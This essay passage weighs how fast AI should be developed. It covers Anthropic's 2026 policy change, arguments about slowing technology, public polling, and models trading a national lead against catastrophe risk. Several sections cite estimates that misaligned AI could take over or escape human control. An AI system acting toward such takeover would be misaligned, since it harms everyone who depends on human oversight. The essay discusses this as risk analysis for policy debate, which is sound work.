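On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the most demanding part of its original policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The head of Google DeepMind had recently expressed a similar concern, that no single company could slow down without regulation.

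Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI had similarly reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without them.

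Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes recommendations for the whole industry and regular risk reports, with provision for outside review. These may well spread, since publishing a report burdens a company far less than halting development. That difference probably explains most of what has happened since 2023. Rivals adopted similar documents, risk levels and tests. They also signed a promise to stop, at a time when stopping was a distant prospect and the promise was unenforceable. Anthropic, which had made the promise first, later dropped it because its competitors would not keep it.

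Critics can fairly say that the race to the top failed here, where it mattered most. Anthropic's defence is that a pause nobody matched would have removed a careful developer from the frontier and left the less careful ones in charge. This is the first-mover argument applied to a single company, and it has the same weakness, which is that Anthropic is judging its own conduct against its rivals'. The concession about second place also weakens the defence, because if a company can influence the others from there, it loses little influence by pausing for a month or two and letting a rival pass. The defence is much stronger against a pause with no end date, which the old policy could have required.

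## Objections to debating the pace of development

Amodei and the White House disagree about how fast AI should develop, but both think the answer matters a great deal. Others think this is the wrong debate, arguing that nobody can choose the pace of a technology, that what people build matters more than how soon it arrives, or that both camps are mainly protecting their own positions.

### Whether anyone can choose the pace

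Technological determinism is the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that societies can only adapt to it. Few scholars defend it in that form, but people often talk as if it were true. Craig Venter, who led one of the two efforts to sequence the human genome, said of editing embryos that "the question is when, not if". *CRISPR Democracy*, an article by Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha in *Issues in Science and Technology*, quotes him to illustrate the "air of inevitability" around the technique.

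Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, proposed a more careful version, the technological completion conjecture. He suggested that if scientific and technological work never effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. A capability here is something like flight, not a particular aircraft. Funding one line of research instead of another can change which capabilities come first, but he expected that better instruments and knowledge would make even a neglected route so easy that a tiny effort would be enough.

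Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach however long people tried, or people might be able to develop a technology and never do so. The conjecture would not apply if research stopped altogether, which could also happen.

Even if the technological completion conjecture is true, it does not settle the debate about pace, because it concerns only what people will eventually be able to do. Bostrom wrote that the results may still depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on laws, on individual choices and on chance, and that people need not use a capability they have. The first-mover argument is about leads of months or years, which the conjecture does not address. Someone who accepts the conjecture can still think that ten more years to prepare for a dangerous technology would be very valuable.

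The claim that AI is unstoppable goes further, since it means nobody can even delay it. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, disputed this in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She suspects that people treat any force above zero as if it were infinitely strong, so they count a temporary delay as no delay and call a rule worthless if it would miss one dangerous project.

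Her evidence is a list of valuable technologies that people have slowed or abandoned because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning, heritable genome editing, geoengineering, new recreational drugs and several kinds of weapon. For example, American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also describes an unintended delay. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

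Grace offers the list as her own guesses, and some of the entries are poor comparisons for AI. Nuclear power and fracking show that a country can slow itself down, but in both cases other countries carried on. France banned fracking in 2011, while the United States became the world's largest producer of natural gas. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while China was building new ones faster than any other country. An official who worries about losing to China would say that slowing AI development carries the same risk.

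Restraint has been much more widespread in human cloning and heritable gene editing, and Grace notes that countries with very different cultures adopted similar rules without an explicit agreement. But no government had much to gain from going ahead, since an edited child takes about twenty years to grow up. Geoengineering would cool a country's rivals as well as the country that paid for it. By contrast, a better AI model can bring in customers, or find flaws in an enemy's computers, within weeks.

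Weapons are the closest match on Grace's list because they give one country power over another, but they are also the entry she is least sure of. She allows that biological and chemical weapons may not be very useful, which would make them easy to give up. The Soviet Union also ran a secret biological weapons programme despite signing a treaty against it. Her list is therefore good evidence that governments and professions can slow a valuable technology, but weaker evidence that rivals will slow down together when the technology would help one of them defeat the other.

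In one respect, AI should be easier to slow than most of the technologies on the list. A frontier model needs enormous numbers of chips that only a few companies can make, so a government that wanted to slow training would have few places to monitor. Anthropic says it has already delayed one round of training by six weeks.

It is also contradictory to say that AI is unstoppable and that America must therefore hurry. If decisions in Washington can speed up American research, they can also slow it down. People who say this usually mean that China's pace is fixed while America's is not. But the evidence that Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models suggests that China's pace depends partly on America's.

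### A race that depends on the danger

Grace also doubts that rivalry forces anyone to race, and explains why with a two-player game. Each player decides whether to build a weapon, which costs 1 unit. A player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Grace then supposes that building AI might also destroy everything, costing each player 10 units, and that this is equally likely whether one player builds or both. If the chance of destruction is 50 per cent, the average results are as follows.

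| | The rival builds | The rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You hold back | −10 | 0 |

When the chance of destruction is between 45 and 90 per cent, each player does best by copying the other, so neither has a reason to build if both expect restraint. Below 45 per cent, building is better whatever the rival does, and above 90 per cent it is never better.

Destroying the world should count as a greater loss than losing a fight, so 10 units is too low for destruction. If the loss were 100 units, building against a rival who holds back would be the better choice only if the chance of destruction was below about 8 per cent. The 90 per cent threshold against a rival who builds would stay the same however large the loss, because that rival has already created the whole danger and a second builder adds nothing to it. If a second project did add danger, or if one side's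 restraint made the other less likely to build, the case for holding back would be stronger than in this game.

### Which way, rather than how fast

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, objects that debate about pace neglects direction. In *Direction, Distribution and Diversity!* (2009), he observed that politicians speak of "the way forward" and describe history as a "race to advance technology" without saying in which direction. Debate then shrinks to questions such as "how fast?" and "who leads?", and people who question the direction are accused of opposing technology in general.

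In a short paper published by Future Agricultures, a research consortium on African farming, he calls such questions "scalar", meaning that their answers are more or less of something on a single scale. He includes questions about pace, efficiency and even social and environmental impact, however much people dispute the measurements. Direction is different, because nobody can rank directions on one scale without first deciding what they want. A government that wants more food, for example, could pay for patented seeds, for plant breeding by farmers, or for better grain stores. All three would produce innovation, but they would benefit different people. Anyone who asks only how fast farming is advancing assumes that someone has already chosen a direction.

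Stirling (2015) argues that powerful interests tend to choose the direction of innovation by closing down the alternatives, so he wants people to explore several directions together instead of joining a "race to the future". In an essay for Technology's Stories, he criticises the "one-track" assumption that each new technology arrives by itself and society then has to adapt. He thinks cultures, institutions and economies also affect which innovations people develop.

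A country can be months behind on the main AI benchmarks but years ahead in something it cares about more. China, for example, has succeeded in exporting facial recognition without leading in AI as a whole. People who argue that the lead gives a country a say over norms often don't specify what the country would be ahead at, and their argument needs them to.

Stirling's argument fits frontier models less well than it fits farming. The abilities of a general model tend to rise together. Training a model to program better usually makes it better at hacking too, and rival laboratories have built very similar systems. Companies and governments have more choice of direction in how they apply the models and in whether they fund narrower tools, such as AlphaFold for proteins, that bring some of the benefits without the general abilities.

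### The idea that law lags behind science

Jasanoff and Hurlbut, who study the relationship between science, law and democracy, object to another common assumption behind the debate about pace, that science has run ahead and law and ethics must catch up. Critics call this idea the "law lag". It implies that the remedy is to slow the scientists or hurry the legislators. Either way, the scientists decide where the technology is going and what counts as a risk, and everyone else can only react.

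They therefore criticise pauses as well as haste. When a group of prominent biologists and ethicists called for a moratorium on heritable editing in April 2015, Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2015) replied in *Human genetic engineering demands more than a moratorium* that a moratorium was no substitute for a richer public debate. After He Jiankui's experiment, scientific academies set up an international commission, whose 2020 report supplied the standard that Kuntz used to decide which edits were legitimate. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2019) called that approach premature in *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing*. They argued that one commission should not set the agenda for countries that regulate so differently.

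The history of embryo research partly supports Jasanoff and Hurlbut, who consider the question of pace too narrow. Britain's Parliament legalised mitochondrial donation before any clinic had used it, and dozens of countries had banned heritable editing before anyone tried it, so law does not always lag behind technology. But wide debate takes time. The British discussion that produced the 14-day rule and a licensing authority lasted twelve years after the first IVF birth. People who want the public to choose the direction of AI need a pace that leaves time for that choice, so they still have to consider how fast development should go.

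### Diffusion instead of invention

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the debate is about the wrong speed. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the much slower process by which people and organisations change how they work. They expect AI's large effects to take decades, as electricity's did. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and they think it should be. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outsiders checked it in a hospital.

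If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a laboratory's lead of a few months matters little, as does a pause of a few months, and governments have plenty of chances to act as each industry adopts the technology. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability of institutions to withstand and recover from harm, and they oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands. Their argument is similar to Ding's account of how countries rise, and the two support each other.

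Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow diffusion is persuasive for hospitals, schools and most offices, where skipping tests to gain a few months would be pointless. It is less persuasive for hacking and automated AI research, the two uses behind Amodei's alarm in September 2026. These need hardly any diffusion, since nobody has to retrain a workforce or redesign a factory first, so there may be no slow stage in which to correct a mistake.

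### Why pace affects control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the link between pace and direction in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not yet know which changes it needs. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. He gives the example of a British Royal Commission in the early 1900s, which thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Its members could not have foreseen suburbs that people cannot live in without a car.

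This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, is worse when a technology spreads faster than people learn about it. Suppose researchers need five years to discover that a product is harmful, because the harm takes that long to appear. If the product spreads at a steady rate and takes 20 years to reach all its eventual users, a quarter of them have it by then, compared with five-sixths if it takes six years. More money or better tools can speed up some learning, but trials that follow patients and court cases that establish liability still take years.

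So the speed of adoption relative to the speed of learning matters most here. This partly concedes Narayanan and Kapoor's point, because a long head start in a laboratory does little to entrench a product that nobody uses yet. It also gives proponents of speed some support. If a rival's products become entrenched first, changing them will be expensive for everyone, as it has been for governments that tried to replace American internet companies.

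Collingridge wanted decision-makers to prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to discover and undo, not to go slowly in general. By that standard, a company that offers an AI model only through its own website does better than one that publishes the weights, regardless of which releases first, because a company can't withdraw published weights.

### Differential technology development

Changing the relative speed of technologies can also steer development. In 2002 Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. This follows from his view about technological completion. If people will eventually get every capability, they can influence only the order in which they get them, and it would be better to have a vaccine before the virus.

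Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and colleagues (2022) developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development*. They distinguished technologies that make a dangerous one safer, those that defend against it and those that can replace it. In AI, the first kind would include a test that detects hidden goals in a model, the second would include software that repairs security flaws before attackers find them, and the third would include a narrow scientific tool that cannot write malware. Grace counts this as one of many ways to slow dangerous AI, along with moving researchers and investment from building powerful but poorly understood systems to understanding them.

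One of Grace's spreadsheet models shows how this could matter even in a race. Each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and half of one side's safety work also helps the other. In her example, the rival puts everything into capabilities. An AI built without safety work has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre outcome. If the rival builds a safe AI, there is still a 5 per cent chance of a poor result. The other side would have an even chance of winning if it also raced, but would certainly lose if it worked only on safety.

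In Grace's models, working only on safety still gives a better outcome than racing. If everything except doom or a mediocre lock-in counts as the best result, racing gives about an 86 per cent chance of it. Working only on safety makes the rival's AI half as dangerous and raises the chance to about 90 per cent. Grace says that her models probably aren't very good, and the result depends on the rival using the safety work. If the rival used none of it, working only on safety would be worse than racing. It is reasonable to assume that a rival will use published alignment research, which any laboratory can read, but much less reasonable to assume this of security measures that a company keeps to itself.

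The main practical difficulty is telling protective technologies from dangerous ones. A model that finds a flaw for a bank's engineers can find the same flaw for a thief. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, but it later helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted, and those products brought in the money for larger models. Companies can still apply the principle in small ways. For example, Anthropic's 14-day waiting period for new frontier models exempts safety work, which gives that work a two-week head start.

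### Whose interests the debate serves

Regulatory capture happens when an industry uses the rules meant to restrain it for its own advantage. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, wrote on X in October 2025 that Anthropic was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Axios reported in December 2026 that he had made the same charge against Amodei's plan for legislation. An established company may welcome required tests, audits and reports because they cost it little compared with its revenue but can put a small competitor out of business.

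*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, cites experts who say that Amodei and the officials who reject his proposal both want to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said that a company whose lead is getting harder to keep wants everyone else to slow down, and predicted that no company would really do so itself. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade called the talk of runaway AI a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

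Amodei asked for tighter chip controls and a slowdown in the same essay, and Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because America would lose its edge over China. Both men want the United States to stay ahead, but that doesn't mean the danger is invented, since a person can fear both losing control of AI and losing to China. Ma's prediction also looks wrong if Anthropic's account of its six-week delay is true.

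Those who dismiss calls for caution as self-serving have interests too. Lighter rules would help the AI start-ups that venture capitalists such as Sacks invest in. If American calls for caution are only a trick, Chinese companies have no reason to respond to them. Motives are also a poor guide because the same interests can lead to opposite arguments. In 2023, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, Sam Altman said people in liberal democracies should cheer on OpenAI's success because the alternative was authoritarian governments. In 2026, when OpenAI was still selling AI, he endorsed Amodei's call to slow down.

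Motive is better used to decide which claims to check first. The US Air Force's interest in a large missile gap was a reason to suspect its figures, but satellite photographs proved them wrong. In the same way, Sacks's charge is a good reason to read the details of Amodei's law. Rules that applied to every small developer would suit Anthropic well, but a waiting period only for frontier models holds back the leading companies most, including Anthropic. Outside evaluators with real access would help settle whether the dangers companies describe exist, whatever the companies' reasons for describing them.

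### What the public says about pace

Company founders and officials have dominated the argument, but opinion polls show that many other people want a say in it. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 per cent said too quickly, as did 54 per cent of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same result from February.

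These questions do not mention any downside of slowing down. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and a survey by Napolitan News Service (2026) address the first-mover argument more directly by setting caution against the risk of falling behind China. The wording makes a large difference to the responses.

| Poll of Americans | What it asked people to choose between | More caution | More speed or fewer rules | Other answers |
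|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 63% | 2% | 19% about right, 16% not sure |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast, too slow or about right | 64% | 8% | 27% about right |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% | None |
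| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Which is the bigger risk: limited regulation, or strict rules that might let countries like China lead the world in AI | 43% | 33% | 23% not sure |

Fox News contrasted rapid advancement with the attractive word "careful" and did not mention that being careful might lose America its lead, so voters could choose caution and assume the country would stay ahead. Napolitan News Service mentioned that risk and let people say they were unsure, and the margin for caution was 10 points, compared with about 60 in the Fox News poll. Caution still led, even among Republicans, more of whom chose limited regulation (48 per cent) than strict rules as the bigger risk. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority favoured stricter rules in April 2026 even when the question mentioned losing the lead to China.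 But a majority in a survey by Swartz's company a year earlier also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of general attitudes to AI. In every survey, more people were negative than positive, although the wording and answer options changed the figures a good deal. When Pew offered a middle answer, for example, 37 per cent chose it.

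Polls like these are weak evidence about whether slowing down would be wise, partly because many people are wrong about who is ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 36 per cent of Americans think China is more advanced in AI and only 12 per cent think the United States is, although measurements show the United States ahead. Some people who would accept losing the lead may believe the United States has already lost it. The mistake also counts against the idea that fear of China makes the public want speed. In the same survey, 43 per cent called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. The figure was 56 per cent among people aged 65 or over and 26 per cent among those under 30.

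The polls are better evidence about who people want to make the decisions. In September 2026, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). People agree much less about who should be in charge. Voters in the Fox News poll divided almost evenly among the technology industry, state governments and Congress, and 11 per cent chose the president. AP-NORC found that 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

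Stirling could fairly object that "too fast" and "too slow" describe only the speed of development. AP-NORC also asked about priorities, which is closer to asking about direction. About 8 in 10 adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). One interviewee, a science teacher in Utah, objected to the reasoning that "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

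Most Americans want to slow AI down without stopping it, but also think the United States must develop it faster than China (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). These goals are hard to combine. If the United States leads by several months, it can do both for a while, but after that it needs China to slow down too. American voters are split on working with other countries. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), 51 per cent wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 per cent wanted the United States to act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and six in ten Republicans chose independence.

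## Weighing a lead against the added risk

Someone who wants both a lead over China and a careful approach to AI may have to give up some of one to get more of the other. Whether it is worth giving up some caution for speed depends on how much speed improves the chance of winning, how much danger it adds, and how bad a rival's victory would be.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a home country and a rival are both trying to build a very powerful AI, and one of them will succeed first. If the home country wins and its system works as intended, the outcome is worth 1. A disaster, such as losing control of the system for good, is worth 0 whoever causes it. The value of a strategy depends on four numbers.

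- p is the home country's chance of winning.
- s is the chance that its system is safe if it wins.
- r is the chance that the rival's system is safe if the rival wins.
- v is the value of a safe win by the rival, judged by the home country's standards. At 0 it is as bad as a disaster, and at 1 it is as good as winning.

On average, a strategy is worth ps + (1 − p)rv. The table compares a careful strategy with a fast one, using invented numbers. Hurrying makes both systems less safe, because the home country tests less and the added pressure leads the rival to test less too.

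| | Careful | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Home country's chance of winning (p) | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Safety of its system (s) | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Safety of the rival's system (r) | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Chance of disaster | 9% | 17% |
| Value if v is 0.5 | 0.740 | 0.755 |
| Value if v is 0.8 | 0.842 | 0.800 |

If a safe rival win is worth a fraction v of a home win, the careful strategy is worth 0.57 + 0.34v and the fast one 0.68 + 0.15v. The two are equal when v is about 0.58, so speed is slightly better when v is 0.5 and care is better when v is 0.8.

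This calculation treats a rival's win as permanent. Human extinction would be permanent, but a rival's influence might fade, as the power of the American nuclear monopoly did. If f is the share of the harm from a rival's win that lasts, v becomes 1 − f(1 − v). When v is 0.5 and half of the harm lasts, v rises to 0.75, and care scores higher than speed, 0.825 to 0.793. At the same starting v, speed is better only if f is above about 0.84. Even for a government that considers a safe rival win as bad as a disaster (v = 0), speed is better only if f is above 0.42.

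Someone who expects AI to let the winner lock in its values can reasonably put f close to 1. Measured leads of a few months suggest a lower value, although a rival could do lasting damage in a short time. The argument for speed therefore depends on both the home country's lead lasting long enough to be useful and the harm from losing being lasting.

### Which inputs decide the answer

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most. In the last two rows, hurrying shifts p by 20 percentage points in favor of whichever side does it.

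| Change to the example | Speed is better if v is below |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.58 |
| Speed raises the home country's chance of winning to 70%, not 80% | 0.22 |
| Speed raises it to only 65% | Never better |
| Speed adds 5 points of risk to each system, not 10 | 0.83 |
| Speed adds 20 points | 0.14 |
| The rival's system is equally safe either way | 0.65 |
| The rival hurries whatever the home country does | 0.87 |
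| The rival hurries only if the home country does | Never better |

The safety of the rival's system makes little difference in this example, because the home country usually wins. The extra chance of winning, the extra risk and the rival's reaction matter much more. If the rival will hurry anyway, hurrying is the better choice for almost anyone who prefers to win. If the rival hurries only because the home country does, both sides end up with their original chances of winning and less safe systems, which is worse at every value of v.

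Two governments with the same values could therefore choose differently because they expect different things of their rival. Evidence that Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models at least partly supports the last row over the one above it.

Choosing v is a moral and political judgement. The main reason to set it low is Anthropic's fear of automated repression. That would be terrible for the people living under an authoritarian winner, and it would affect others to the extent that the winner exported its system or used force abroad. But a safe win by a rival would also produce medicines and economic growth. Setting v at 0.5 is a strong claim for a government to make about a competitor, because it means that half of everything good about the future would be lost after a rival's safe win.

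### How far experts disagree about the risk

Most published estimates describe the overall chance of a catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several, including Amodei's figure of 10 to 25 per cent and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of 20 per cent. The choice between care and speed depends on how much the risk changes with speed, and far fewer people have estimated that.

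In 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the overall chance that misaligned AI takes over at about 40 per cent. He thought the chance would still be perhaps 20 per cent if Anthropic were the leading company and had three months to spend on extra care. He expected it to be substantially lower with a lead of two or three years spent well on safety, but he gave no figure and thought such a lead unlikely.

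Greenblatt disagrees with Amodei mainly about what current evidence can show. Greenblatt expects AI that automates AI research to become vastly more capable than people, perhaps quickly, and doubts that today's methods could control it. He thinks Amodei relies too much on the behaviour of current models.

His estimates support having a lead, since a developer with years to spare could make its system much safer. They give much less support to hurrying, because skipping tests might gain a company weeks, and a lead improves safety only if the developer stops and uses the time to make its system safer.

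In an example from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), forecasters who say they are highly uncertain put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 per cent if development continues at full speed. They estimate that the chance would fall to around 40 per cent, with the United States still ahead of China, if outside assessors limited the risk each company could take. The limit would average about 1 per cent a month for each of three companies. The forecasters call this limit enormously high, since American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

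The answer depends on how much risk speed adds. If a safe win by a rival is worth nothing, the assumption most favourable to speed, hurrying is justified only if it raises the chance of winning by a larger factor than it lowers the chance of a safe system. On the AI Futures Project's figures, hurrying cuts the chance of a safe system from 0.60 to 0.25, so it would have to make the home country 2.4 times as likely to win. Surveys of AI researchers report median risks of only 5 to 10 per cent. If the risk at full speed were 5 per cent and care could remove all of it, hurrying would have to make the home country only about 1.05 times as likely to win.

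### Whether extra time makes AI safer

Slowing down reduces danger only if someone uses the time well. Gan (2026) models this uncertainty in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, using the AI Futures Project's figures. In the model, a laboratory divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, the laboratory takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe in that time.

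In one plan, the laboratory spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original path 12 months late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can make the same progress with an eighth of that power instead of half, and keep using the rest for safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent, even if safety research is only 69 per cent as productive as the main scenario assumes. Customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of service.

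If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can be harmful. A rule that limited research to about 8 per cent of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because dangerous models would be in use for longer. A rule that made laboratories use older models for their research would raise it by about 17 points. An early 12-month pause would still lower the risk by almost 5 points, because the laboratory would have more computing power after the pause and could pass through the most dangerous stages faster.

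Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan chose a figure for it that reproduces the AI Futures Project's guess about pacing, so the 8 per cent follows from that guess and is not separate evidence for it. The model also includes no rival, only a 12-month limit on any delay. That limit matches the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped.

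### The cost of delayed benefits

Slowing down also delays cures and economic growth. In the example with v at 0.8, care scores 0.842 and speed scores 0.800, so care remains better unless the delay destroys more than 5 per cent of the value of a safe outcome. If the benefits would last for centuries, a year's delay destroys well under 1 per cent of that value.

Delay is worse for people who will die before the benefits arrive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considered only people alive now. He compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and found that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years, and a safe superintelligence would extend that to 1,000. Launching it would raise their life expectancy to 50 years even if it had a 95 per cent chance of killing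 them at launch.

That calculation compares launching with never launching, which is different from choosing between launching now and launching a year later. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7 per cent of the world's population, so on this view a year of waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Illness and impatience would raise the threshold somewhat. Deaths during a delay would take about seven years to reach the 5 per cent of the population that would make speed better in the example. In many cases, Bostrom prefers to move quickly to a capable system and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

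The 58-year-old mathematician Olle Haggstrom is among the people this reasoning is supposed to save, but he called accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent" and thinks the race may kill him before he reaches 65. The comparison with surgery is also morally flawed, because patients consent to their own operations, while a company launching a superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who had not consented.

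The answer also depends on how much extra wealth is worth. Economists describe this with risk aversion, a number that measures how quickly further gains in consumption lose value. When it is above 1, there is a limit to how much better off wealth can make anyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that a planner should then tolerate very little risk of extinction, however fast AI makes the economy grow. When it is 1 or below, the planner should accept much more risk, and more still if growth is faster.

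### Why a better technology may deserve slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, found that a country should sometimes adopt a technology more slowly the more promising it is. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, which they call a disaster. If it does, the harm in each sector grows with the technology's power, and some sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

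Nobody knows at the start whether there will be a disaster, but each year without one makes it less likely. In the main example, people begin by thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming and that, if it is, it will take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, they should put the chance at about 8 per cent, and after 40 years at about 3 per cent. A sector should switch to the new technology once its extra output outweighs the expected loss, so the least dangerous sectors should go first and the others should follow as confidence grows.

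If the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8 per cent a year, it should take almost 60. One reason for the longer time is that a faster-improving technology does more harm if it goes wrong. The other is that when benefits grow almost as fast as people discount the future, most of their value lies far ahead, so starting a little late loses little of the total.

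Companies left to themselves adopt a new technology too quickly, since they bear only part of the harm. They may also introduce it to sectors in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. They suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until there is good evidence that it is safe.

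The figures of 40 and 60 years are rough because they depend on guesses about the size and likelihood of the harm. The general result also has limits, most of which Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge. In their model, people learn about the danger simply as time passes, but in reality a country may have to use a technology to discover its faults. If regulators could prevent misuse, faster adoption could become the better choice. The model also has no rival country, so a government worried about China would need to add one. Because the model concerns adoption, it does not show that a country should invent slowly, but it does count against skipping safety checks to spread AI through hospitals, schools and public services sooner.

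### Whether faster progress can lower total risk

The Oxford economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote the essays on superintelligence and military advantage, make the best theoretical argument for speed in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They start from the idea that some stages of technology are dangerous for as long as people remain in them, such as a world with nuclear weapons and no reliable defence against them. If a stage carries a 1 per cent risk each year, the total risk is about 10 per cent over ten years and about 5 per cent over five, so reaching a safer stage sooner would reduce the total.

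Stopping would not help, because even a small constant risk accumulates until collapse is almost certain. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, civilisation has about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 5,000.

Their argument also relies on wealth. Poor societies accept dangerous technologies because they badly need the income, while rich ones can afford to give up some income for safety. Risk could therefore rise and then fall as the world grows richer, and faster growth would make the fall come sooner. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the trade-off as higher risk each year in return for fewer years at risk. In one example with a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival, suddenly gaining ten years of progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

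An AI race differs from the leap Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe, which brings every technology forward equally, including protective ones. A race brings forward one technology and may take people away from making it safe. Their basic calculation also assumes that the yearly danger of each stage stays the same however fast people pass through it. If racing halved the time spent at a stage but tripled the yearly danger because tests were cut, the total risk would go up.

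The danger may also come from building a new system rather than living with it. If each new system carried a fixed chance of catastrophe, building the same systems sooner would not change the total risk, but the total would rise if building them faster made each one more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of speed is ambiguous in such cases, and that their favourable results assume governments respond sensibly to danger. They also say that their argument gives no reason to avoid regulating risky technologies. In an updated version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) concluded that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

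A participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, objected that fear of conquest can lead a government to spend on dangerous technology however rich it is, so wealth alone may not bring the safer policies that the argument expects. This is the objection most relevant to a race between countries.

Both pairs of economists could be right about different dangers. Waiting makes sense if the new technology is the main danger and people will discover its faults over time, while hurrying makes sense if the world is already in danger and the new technology can remove that danger. Advanced AI fits the first case better for now, since the worry is about systems that nobody has built. Protective technologies such as vaccines fit the second, and a country can speed them up separately.

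### Whether "someone worse would do it" is an excuse

The break-even calculation assumes that someone will build the technology in any case. Many people who work on it assume the same, and they often add that someone less careful would replace them if they stopped. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in 1975, using cases such as a scientist who develops chemical and biological weapons on the grounds that somebody else would otherwise do it.

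Glover judged actions mainly by their consequences, so he accepted that the excuse could sometimes be sound. But he thought people should also consider side effects, such as the example they set. Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project did not delay the bomb, but it gave weight to his later campaign against nuclear weapons, for which he shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

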